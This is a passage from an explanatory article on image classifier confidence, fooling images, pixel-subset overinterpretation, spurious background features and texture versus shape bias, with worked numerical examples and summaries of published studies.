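Wald and colleagues also proved that if the features follow bell curves and the classifier computes a weighted sum of them, calibration in enough different places forces the weight of every spurious feature to zero. The number of places must be more than twice the number of spurious features, and the places must differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways. Neural networks are not weighted sums of a few features, and nobody can count the spurious features in a photograph, so the theorem doesn't show that any real classifier ignores them. Comparing places also can't expose a feature that accompanies the class equally often in all of them. If every available collection of camel photographs came from deserts like the first one, the comparison wouldn't reveal that a classifier relied on the sand.

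### Is the score still useful?

Many users want a confidence score only to decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. For that, the score has to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be a probability or explain the prediction.

On familiar images, predictions made with higher confidence are usually more likely to be correct. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 that labelled about 93% of the test images correctly. When one correct and one wrong prediction were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence 92.3% of the time. A closely related score, which measures how spread out the ten softmax values are, worked equally well. Accepting only the 85% of predictions that this second score ranked as most certain reduced the error rate from 7.1% to 2.1%. These results come from one training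 run of one network, but they agree with larger comparisons, and confidence remains the standard way to rank predictions by likely error.

Ranking correct predictions above wrong ones is separate from being calibrated. A classifier that gave 60% to every correct prediction and 59% to every wrong one would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated. The program that always answers "cat, 10%" is calibrated but cannot rank anything. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports experiments in which temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but did not improve the ranking. Averaging the outputs of several networks improved both.

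The activations can improve the ranking, but only with some methods. Gogulapati also measured how far an image's activations were from the average for its predicted class, and combining this distance with confidence made the ranking worse. Shin and Kim explain that such distances mostly duplicate information already in the confidence score, so they removed the main directions of variation and measured how unusual the remainder was for the predicted class. Combined with confidence, their measure ranked predictions at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. The gains were largest for natural changes, such as photographs of objects in unusual positions, and small where confidence already ranked predictions well.

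Ranking predictions by confidence can fail badly when a spurious feature points to the wrong class. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that accept only predictions above a confidence threshold. One, which predicted hair colour from photographs of faces, had learned to use gender as a clue. Raising the threshold improved its overall accuracy. But for the combination of hair colour and gender that it got wrong most often, raising the threshold reduced accuracy, because the most confident predictions in that group were the most likely to be wrong. A strong misleading clue adds to the wrong class's logit, as the sand did on the empty dune.

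The results were mixed for birds in front of misleading backgrounds and for chest X-rays. The X-ray classifier was meant to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube, so a visible tube is a clue that the patient has the condition. The clue fails for patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues then trained classifiers to be about equally accurate in every group, and raising the threshold for these classifiers improved accuracy in all of them. However, this training requires a group label for every training photograph, so someone must already have identified the misleading feature.

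## Can a classifier be confident when nothing recognisable is there?

A person can see the sand, gender and chest tubes that misled the classifiers in the last section, but classifiers can also be very confident about images in which people recognise nothing. The best-known examples come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At every step it picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the altered image scores higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image.

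The program altered images in two ways. The direct method started from noise and changed pixel values one by one. The patterned method computed each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves, so its images tended to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used the patterned method to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could often recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped the program would produce recognisable pictures too.

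The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. After 5,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence in the patterned images was 88.11%, about the same as for photographs. The direct method reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, but its images for 45 of the 1,000 classes still reached 99%. LeNet, which was trained on handwritten digits, was easier to fool, with both methods reaching a median of 99.99% within 200 rounds.

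People who know the label of a patterned image can often see why the network gave it that label. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" has orange on blue. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave the same label to about 64% of the images bred on the first. But both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6%, so the search had also exploited quirks of the first network.

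### Do newer networks resist?

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later networks. They also tried a much simpler search, itself called SPOOF, which starts from a black picture and repeatedly sets one colour channel of a random pixel to a random value. It keeps a change only if the network's confidence in the target class rises, and makes 50,000 attempts per class. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

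| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, original length | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Direct, original length | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct, longer | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Share of pixels SPOOF changed | 2.4% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

The AlexNet results are close to the original ones. The vision transformer was the easiest to fool with noise, although it is the newest of the three designs. SPOOF's images are nearly black, with a few scattered dots. SPOOF sometimes failed, which the medians do not show. Its average confidence was only 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, but 99% on the transformer.

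The transformer's design dates from 2020, so these results don't establish how the newest classifiers behave. CLIP has a related weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made single images that CLIP scores highly for many unrelated descriptions at once. An ordinary classifier can't give many classes high scores at once, because its softmax scores must sum to one.

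One defence is to add a class for fooling images and train the network to recognise them. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new AlexNet this way, its median confidence in new patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The defence did not help LeNet, even after 15 rounds of breeding images and retraining. Gupta and colleagues found that it gave much less protection. Their retrained AlexNet still gave patterned images a median confidence of 84%, and SPOOF reached at least 97% on all three networks when it was allowed three times as many attempts. However, they retrained only the final layer, a weaker defence than training a whole new network.

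These images show that a high score is not evidence that a picture resembles the training photographs. They all come from a deliberate search, though, so a camera might never produce one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the high scores result from what classifiers learn. Training rewards a network for separating huskies from cats, and the network can do that by dividing up the whole space of possible images, including the vast parts that contain no photographs.

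### Why confidence can grow far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that high confidence is almost unavoidable far from the training data for a large family of networks. These networks are built from convolutions or other weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling.

These networks are piecewise linear. The space of possible images splits into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights and constants can change only when a ReLU switches between zero and a positive output, or when a max-pooling window takes its maximum from a different position.

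Multiplying all the pixel values of any image by a growing number α moves the image in a straight line from region to region. The image can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. Since there are finitely many regions, the image eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The fastest-rising logit gets ever further ahead of the others, so its softmax score approaches 100%.

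The simplest case has one input, x, and two classes with logits 2x and x. The confidence in the first class is

exp(2x) / (exp(2x) + exp(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The network's confidence is 73.1% at x = 1, 98.2% at x = 4 and 99.995% at x = 10. If all the training examples had x between 0 and 1, the network would be most confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Temperature scaling only shifts the effect to larger values of x. With a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches 98.2% at x = 8 instead of x = 4.

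The theorem holds for almost every direction unless two classes have identical weights in the same region, which would be unlikely in a trained network. A more serious limitation is that a pixel can't be brighter than white, so no real image can be arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

They therefore tested whether the effect still occurs when pixel values stay within the allowed range. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then lowered any value above the maximum to the maximum. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median multiplier was 8.1, which would leave about 88% of the values at the maximum, so a typical result is mostly white with coloured specks. Networks trained on four image collections still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images. This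 result comes from experiments on a few networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it for others.

Hein and colleagues also found a way to reduce confidence in noise. During training, their program searches near each noise image for the version that gets the highest confidence, and penalises that confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in such worst-case noise from 100% to 11%, without making it less accurate on photographs. But it had little effect on confidence in unfamiliar objects. The network's average confidence in photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, stayed at 76%.

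Many newer networks fall outside the theorem. Vision transformers contain layer norm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard average and spread, so multiplying the input by ten no longer multiplies everything after that step by ten. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that a single layer norm keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class, though small real networks behaved the same way in their tests.

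Bounded logits can still give very high confidence. With two classes, a logit lead of 4 is enough for 98%. SPOOF's success with the vision transformer suggests that layer norm does not solve the problem in practice.

### How few pixels are enough?

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started from real photographs and only removed pixels. This addresses the possible objection that static and black canvases are irrelevant to photographs.

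A sufficient input subset is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the confidence at or above a chosen threshold when every other pixel is masked, here by replacing it with the average value over the dataset. If x_S is the photograph with only the pixels in S left visible, f is the confidence in the predicted class and τ is the threshold, the condition is

f(x_S) ≥ τ

To find such a set, the program masks each remaining pixel in turn to measure the effect on the classifier's confidence, then removes the pixel whose masking lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels are left, then puts them back in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

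Suppose a picture has four pixels, which add 3, 2, 1 and −2 to the predicted class's lead over the only other class. A masked pixel adds nothing.

| Pixels left | Lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, −2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 3, 2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% |

For a threshold of 98%, the subset is the pixels worth 3 and 2. The classifier is more confident on this subset than on the whole picture because the program first removed the pixel that counted against the class.

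Carter and colleagues ran this search on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional networks. On average, less than 5% of a picture was enough for 99% confidence. The ResNet18 needed only 2.5%, or about 26 of the 1,024 pixels, and temperature scaling raised this only to 3.5%. An adversarially trained network was also confident on pixel subsets that looked meaningless.

They then kept exactly 5% of each test picture, about 51 pixels. The networks had been trained on whole pictures, but they classified these remnants almost as accurately as the originals (94.8% against 95.2% for the ResNet18) and with slightly higher average confidence. Four people who tried to name 100 of these remnants were right 19.2% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40% when 30% of the pixels were visible and to 68% when half were.

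ImageNet photographs are too large for the one-by-one search, which would take about 4 billion runs of the network per photograph, so Carter and colleagues used the gradient to choose 100 pixels to remove at a time. For Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, 9.1% of the picture was enough on average for 90% confidence. Many of the remaining pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mainly on the plate and table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

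Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. To test whether the pixels carried real information, they trained new networks on only the 5% remnants of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. These networks classified the remnants of the test pictures with 92.5% to 95% accuracy, almost as well as networks trained and tested on whole pictures. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% remnants reached 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for the original network. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks contain patterns that people can't see but that are enough to predict the labels.

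Yet other networks that had already finished training classified the remnants poorly. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, had 25.8% accuracy on the first one's remnants. Carter and colleagues infer that a picture contains many different patterns and that each network learns its own.

### Are masked pictures a fair test?

A picture with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set, and the masking itself can affect the prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs pushed a ResNet-50 towards labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the picture was black, the model's new labels had little to do with the photograph. The shape of the mask also matters. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022)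 reports that removing random patches reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) points out that a real object in front of the subject, like a mask, hides some pixels and leaves the others unchanged. This is a good reason to treat a picture with one region covered as a legitimate input. It doesn't justify masking everything except 51 scattered dots, because no real object hides a subject that way.

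The objection still applies, even though the bias that Jain and colleagues describe usually destroys the correct label and the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment kept it. The subset search selects for masks that keep the label, and there are more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose 26 pixels out of 1,024. SPOOF shows that a search can raise a network's confidence in almost any class to nearly 100% with a few dots on a black background. The subset search can only use colours from the photograph, but it might partly succeed for the same reason.

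Running the search for a wrong class would help decide this. If a photograph of a cat yielded small subsets for "ship" as easily as for "cat", the subsets would show more about how the network responds to dots than about cats. Carter and colleagues searched only for the class the network predicted.

### Does the choice of pixels give away the label?

The retraining result seems to avoid the masking problem, because the new networks were trained only on masked pictures, but it is vulnerable to label leakage, where the choice of which pixels to keep reveals the label. Suppose a program keeps only the top left pixel of every cat picture and only the bottom right pixel of every dog picture. A new network could learn to tell cats from dogs perfectly from the position of the visible pixel, even if the pixel's colour contained no information. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*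 (2024) defines a selection as free of label leakage if knowing how the program chose the pixels does not change the probability of any label.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a trained network to select the pixels in the test pictures too, after the network had classified each whole picture. The positions of the kept pixels could therefore encode its prediction. The results for networks trained on pixels selected using another network fit this possibility well.

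| Network that chose the pixels | Network trained on them | Accuracy on remnants | Trained network's usual accuracy on whole pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels. A ResNet20 normally gets 92.5% from whole pictures, but it got 94.9% from 5% of the pixels when the more accurate ResNet18 had picked them. The choice of pixels probably passed on some of what the ResNet18 had learned, since it is hard to see how else discarding 95% of a picture could help. This would also explain why new networks could learn to classify the remaining pixels while fully trained ones could not, because a network would need training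 to use the information carried by the choice of pixels.

Carter and colleagues also trained networks on randomly chosen pixels, so the choice of pixels couldn't leak information about the label. With 5% of the pixels, these networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times chance. With 10% on ImageNet, an Inception v3 reached 64.5%. Sparse pixels therefore contain a lot of real information. But a tenth of an Inception v3 input is about 8,900 pixels, almost nine times as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 picture, so the network may be recognising a coarse version of the object. These results don't establish that benchmarks are full of patterns invisible to people.

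### Enough is not the same as used

Even if masking caused no problems, finding a subset of pixels would show only that those pixels are enough for high confidence. In the four-pixel example, the pixels worth 3 and 2 were enough for 98%, but the score for the whole picture also depended on the other two. A photograph can contain several separate subsets that are each enough. If a traffic light and the sky behind it would each produce 90% confidence alone, the network may still use the light even if a search finds the sky first.

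*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes between sufficient, necessary and adjustment pixels. Sufficient pixels keep the label when everything else is masked, and necessary pixels change it when they are masked. A set that is both sufficient and necessary may still give a different confidence from the whole picture, and adjustment pixels are the extra pixels needed to match that confidence. To show that the prediction relied on the sky, one would have to change the sky and leave the traffic light unchanged.

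### Repeating the test on newer networks

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for small sufficient sets of pixels for 15 networks, including large vision transformers. Their program covers large blocks of the picture in various combinations, then splits the blocks that preserve the label into smaller ones. It ranks the pixels by importance over many such runs, then adds them to a blank picture in that order until the original label returns, with whatever confidence.

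The sets were smallest for the ConvNeXt and EVA networks, at 5% to 8% of the picture, compared with 10% to 16% for the other vision transformers and 23% to 25% for the Inception family. Sets from different networks overlapped little, as in the earlier study. But in previous tests of the program, its sets nearly always lay on or overlapped the object, whereas Carter and colleagues found sets on plates and sky.

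The difference may come from the search method rather than the networks, since both studies included an Inception v3. Carter and colleagues needed 9.1% of the picture for 90% confidence, while Kelly and colleagues needed 24% just to keep the label. The 9.1% figure covers only photographs that the network was already confident about, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a search that removes scattered pixels can find combinations that a search through blocks would miss. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues got subsets concentrated at the edges of the picture when they used the gradient, but generally not when they removed pixels one by one. The location of a subset is therefore weak evidence about where the network finds its information.

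Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because a program can delete patches from the input instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually gave the same label or a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also recommends deletion as the cleaner test. But deletion works only on whole patches, so it can't show whether a transformer would recognise a few scattered pixels.

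The meaning of a small sufficient set is also unclear. Carter and colleagues treat it as a warning sign, partly because wrongly classified pictures had smaller sets than correctly classified ones. Averaging several networks, or randomly masking a fifth of the pixels during training and testing, made the sets larger. The masking also raised the ResNet18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged pictures from 75% to 80%. Kelly and colleagues suggest that small sets may indicate overfitting, or may show that a network copes well when parts of the picture are hidden. Contrary to the earlier result, wrong predictions in their study needed slightly larger sets than correct ones, by about 2.6% of the picture's area.

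## Do classifiers recognise the object, its surroundings or its texture?

Many of the small pixel subsets in the last section lay on a plate or in the sky, but that does not show that a network uses the plate or the sky when it classifies a whole photograph. A more direct test is to give the classifier a real photograph of the usual surroundings without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for ImageNet, and the example of classifiers labelling bird feeders "hummingbird" comes from their study.

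### Finding the bird feeder

Before collecting such photographs, one has to know what to look for, and nobody has a list of the things that accompany each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for candidates in the network itself. A class's logit is a sum of contributions from the units of the last hidden layer. They listed these contributions for every training photograph of a class, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the lists varied most. This splits the logit in a new way:

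zₖ = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

Here αₗ is the amount that component l adds for this photograph, compared with the average photograph of the class. A component can combine many units, and different components tend to pick out different groups of training photographs. One of the "hummingbird" components picked out photographs with a feeder, which appears in about 15% of the class's training photographs.

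They then made a feature visualisation of each component by starting from a plain grey picture and changing it, within a limit, to raise αₗ. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because an ordinary network would have produced speckle. For each class, they kept the ten components whose pictures got the highest confidence. If a picture shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still labels it "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder may be enough for the label.

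For each component, a person looked at its picture, the five training photographs with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps of the areas responsible. The person marked the component if all of these pointed mainly to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

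To check that these features mattered in real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million images in another collection, OpenImages, by αₗ. Among the top 625 for "freight car", they found 179 that showed no freight car but that all four classifiers they tested labelled "freight car". These photographs mainly had graffiti in common. Eucalyptus leaves likewise led classifiers to label photographs without koalas "koala".

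Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In the first, called spurious class extension, classifiers apply a class's label to photographs that show only something that often accompanies the object. For example, they label a feeder with no bird "hummingbird". Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this error because the test set contains few such photographs. In the second, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Fireboats and fountains both have jets of water, but more of the training photographs with jets show fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". Both errors can occur together, as when classifiers label photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

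This work produced Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people confirmed that each photograph shows the spurious feature and not the class object. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports how many of the photographs for six classes the classifiers still gave the class label. The two ordinary ResNet-50s in the table have the same design but different trained weights.

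| Label | What the photographs show | ResNet-50, first weights | ResNet-50, later weights | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | feeders, red flowers | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Freight car | graffiti | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Fireboat | jets of water | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Gondola | houses by a river | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| Flagpole | US flags | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
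| Koala | plants and trees | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

Neuhaus and colleagues only included a photograph if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. They do show that quite different networks misclassify the same photographs, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from the training set.

The names of the features are less certain. When MaungMaung and colleagues changed the colour of a red flower in a photograph that a classifier had labelled "hummingbird", the label changed too. This is a single example, but it suggests that "bird feeder" may be a loose description of a component that responds partly to red.

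### Larger training sets and a repair

Neuhaus and colleagues compared many networks using the AUC (area under the curve). For "hummingbird", this is the probability that a random test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher softmax score for "hummingbird" than a random photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that could not tell the two groups apart would score 0.5. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes, before and after a repair described below.

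| Network | Training images | AUC | AUC after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | full ImageNet collection, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | full ImageNet collection, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Training first on the full ImageNet collection helps a good deal. One likely reason is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes there, so a network has to learn to separate them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. The network's design seems to matter less. The ConvNeXt in the second row may have scored low partly because a smaller ConvNeXt helped to choose the photographs.

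A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank against each other. The ConvNeXt-L with the larger training set has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it gives that label to more than 70% of the photographs that show only handwriting. For "puck", its AUC is 0.69 and it gets every photograph wrong. Pucks are tiny in the training photographs and sometimes out of view, so Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network learned to recognise ice hockey rather than the puck.

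Their repair, SpuFix, needs no retraining. It removes the marked components' positive contributions from the logit:

repaired zₖ = zₖ − sum over marked components of max(αₗ, 0)

Suppose a photograph of a feeder gives "hummingbird" a logit of 6, of which the feeder component contributes 4, and the other two classes have logits of 2 and 0.5. The confidence in "hummingbird" is then 98%. After SpuFix removes the feeder component, the hummingbird's logit is 2 and its score drops to 45%. If a photograph has less of the feature than usual, αₗ is negative and SpuFix does not remove the component.

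To repair another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's contributions that best tracks αₗ across the training photographs. The table shows that this transfer works only modestly. The repair does much more for the network in which the components were found. It raised that network's AUC for "flagpole" from 0.28 to 0.82 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues had also used αₗ to help select the test photographs, so they tested the repair on 30 new ones chosen without it. The repair reduced the number of wrong labels from 21 to 7.

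### When surroundings are good evidence

People also use context to recognise objects. A small dark blur on an ice rink is probably a puck, and the rink is part of the evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues accept this, and call a spurious feature harmful only when it is enough to produce the label without the object. It is sensible for a classifier to raise the "hummingbird" logit a little when an image contains a feeder, but not by so much that it predicts "hummingbird" even when there is no bird.

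Researchers can measure how much the surroundings matter by separating them from the object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and had a program fill the holes. Six representative networks still gave the missing object's label to 13.3% of these scenes, whereas random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. About a quarter of the networks' wrong answers named one of the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

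Bersch and colleagues also showed the networks the objects alone on black, white or noisy backgrounds. Accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The networks therefore relied mostly on the object, though some of the drop may come from the unnatural backgrounds rather than the missing context.

They then pasted the objects into other scenes, ranked by how different the scene's original class was from the object's. They measured this difference by comparing the final-layer weights that ten classifiers give the two classes. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, by 9 to 19 points from the most similar scenes to the least similar, in all 35 models tested, including CLIP. But the steady fall depends on the choice of measure. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the scenes by the meanings of the class names instead, the curves had different shapes. For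 some scenes, more often ones with human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

One vision transformer sometimes mislabelled an image even though it had information about the object. In these cases, many individual patches indicated the right class, but the extra vector that supplies the class scores indicated a wrong one. Bersch and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points by using the patches to re-rank the network's answers. They measured this gain on the same images they used to develop the method, so it may be smaller on new ones.

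An average like this hides large differences between objects. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest combinations. Compared with a plain grey background, clouds lowered their accuracy on airplanes by 4 percentage points, grass by 44 and buildings by 51. No background changed their accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Perhaps the many dog breeds in ImageNet force a network to learn in detail what dogs look like, while an airplane is often just a shape against the sky, but Li did not test this.

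Li then gave each object a different background, choosing the combination that was hardest for the first half of the classifiers, and tested the other half on that combination with new photographs. Pasting can change a classifier's answers, so Li kept only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when he pasted each object back into its own photograph. They were 43.7% accurate on the chosen combination and 50.3% accurate on random ones. The combination was therefore also hard for classifiers and photographs that Li had not used to choose it, although most of the drop in accuracy came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

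The best-known medical case involving surroundings is a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that it worked well on images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and less well on images from elsewhere. According to Neuhaus and colleagues' summary of the finding, the network had learned to identify the hospital. If 40% of one hospital's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 2% of another's did, a network that recognised the hospital could lower its loss without examining the lungs. As with the camels and the sand, testing on new X-rays from the same two hospitals would not expose this, but testing on X-rays from a third hospital could.

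### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, learn from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. Tests on models from 2025 and earlier suggest that they still learn many accidental links, even though the added variety might be expected to dilute those found in any one collection.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues started with about 11,000 multiple-choice questions that the model GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading clue, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" when the sun is shining. For each suspected case, they used an image generator to make ten pictures with the clue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the clue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by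 30 percentage points or more.

On the 124 original questions, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. They scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The comparison with guessing understates the models' ability, because Yang and colleagues selected questions that one of the models had answered incorrectly. The generated pictures are a better test of the other models, and scores on them ranged from 23% to 51%.

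Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading clues raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Further training on the generated pictures raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35% to 78% on kinds of clue it had not been trained on. But its accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by 14 points, presumably because some of the clues it had learned to ignore are useful most of the time.

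*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looks for images that, like the empty bird feeder in Spurious ImageNet, lead a model to report an object that is absent. It tests models with questions such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" about pictures with no leopard. The program adjusts an image generator until a model answers "yes" while a separate object detector finds no such object. It then searches billions of web images for real photographs that resemble the generated one and checks whether they also produce a "yes".

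The search found more than 950,000 such images, in about 19,000 groups, for three models and 380 kinds of object. Some links are obvious, such as mountainsides and the ptarmigan, a bird that lives on them. Others are odd, such as beads and leopards, which may be connected through beads with a leopard pattern. People checked a sample for one model and found that 5% of the images did contain the object and another 8% were unclear.

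Many of the images also caused errors in models that had not been used in the search. One model with CLIP as its vision network wrongly answered "yes" for 60% of them, compared with 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama 3.2. A model can do well on this test by answering "yes" less often, so Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark in which half of the images contain the object. GPT-4o-mini had the best accuracy, 86%, but still reported the object in 23% of the images that lacked it.

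### Airplanes with the texture of clocks

A classifier can also go wrong on the object itself, if it recognises a cat by its fur and makes little use of its outline. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether texture or shape matters more, using images in which the two conflict. They made the images with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and repaints it with the texture of another. Style transfer represents texture by a Gram matrix, which records which channels are active together. Feature visualisation uses the same kind of matrix to make varied pictures. One of their images has the shape of an airplane and the texture of a clock.

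The test set has 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, made from 160 pictures that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures, in 16 classes. A network's shape bias is

shape bias = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape or the texture)

People mostly chose the shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies by texture in 70% to 80% of cases, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

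Another result from 2019 seemed to support this. Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, which classify a photograph from small local features and ignore how they are arranged. BagNets did surprisingly well on ImageNet. If local features are nearly enough, an ordinary network gains little by learning the overall shape. This doesn't prove that ordinary networks don't learn shape, but for several years the usual view was that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

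The cue-conflict images have since attracted a lot of criticism. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object, so the images contain much more texture than shape. The "texture" also includes colours and pieces of outline. The people tested answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. In support of the objection about backgrounds, *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had.

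Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that most cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their answers matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. The shape bias excludes the other 75%, for which the answers matched neither. The usual procedure limits the networks to the classes in the test, which raises the shape and texture figures to 20% and 30% and lowers texture's share of the matching answers from 84% to 60%.

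Another weakness of the formula is that it gives the same shape bias, 0.8, to a network that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures and to one that recognises 8% and 2%.

### Preference and reliance

Even with perfect images, a conflict would only show which cue wins when the two disagree. In nearly all real photographs they agree. Suppose that an object's shape adds 4 to the logit of its class, its texture adds 5, and a class with no evidence has a logit of 0. If "airplane" and "clock" are the only classes, the network gives these results:

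| Picture | Airplane logit | Clock logit | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airplane | 9 | 0 | Airplane, 99.99% |
| Airplane without its texture | 4 | 0 | Airplane, 98% |
| Airplane without its shape | 5 | 0 | Airplane, 99% |
| Airplane shape, clock texture | 4 | 5 | Clock, 73% |

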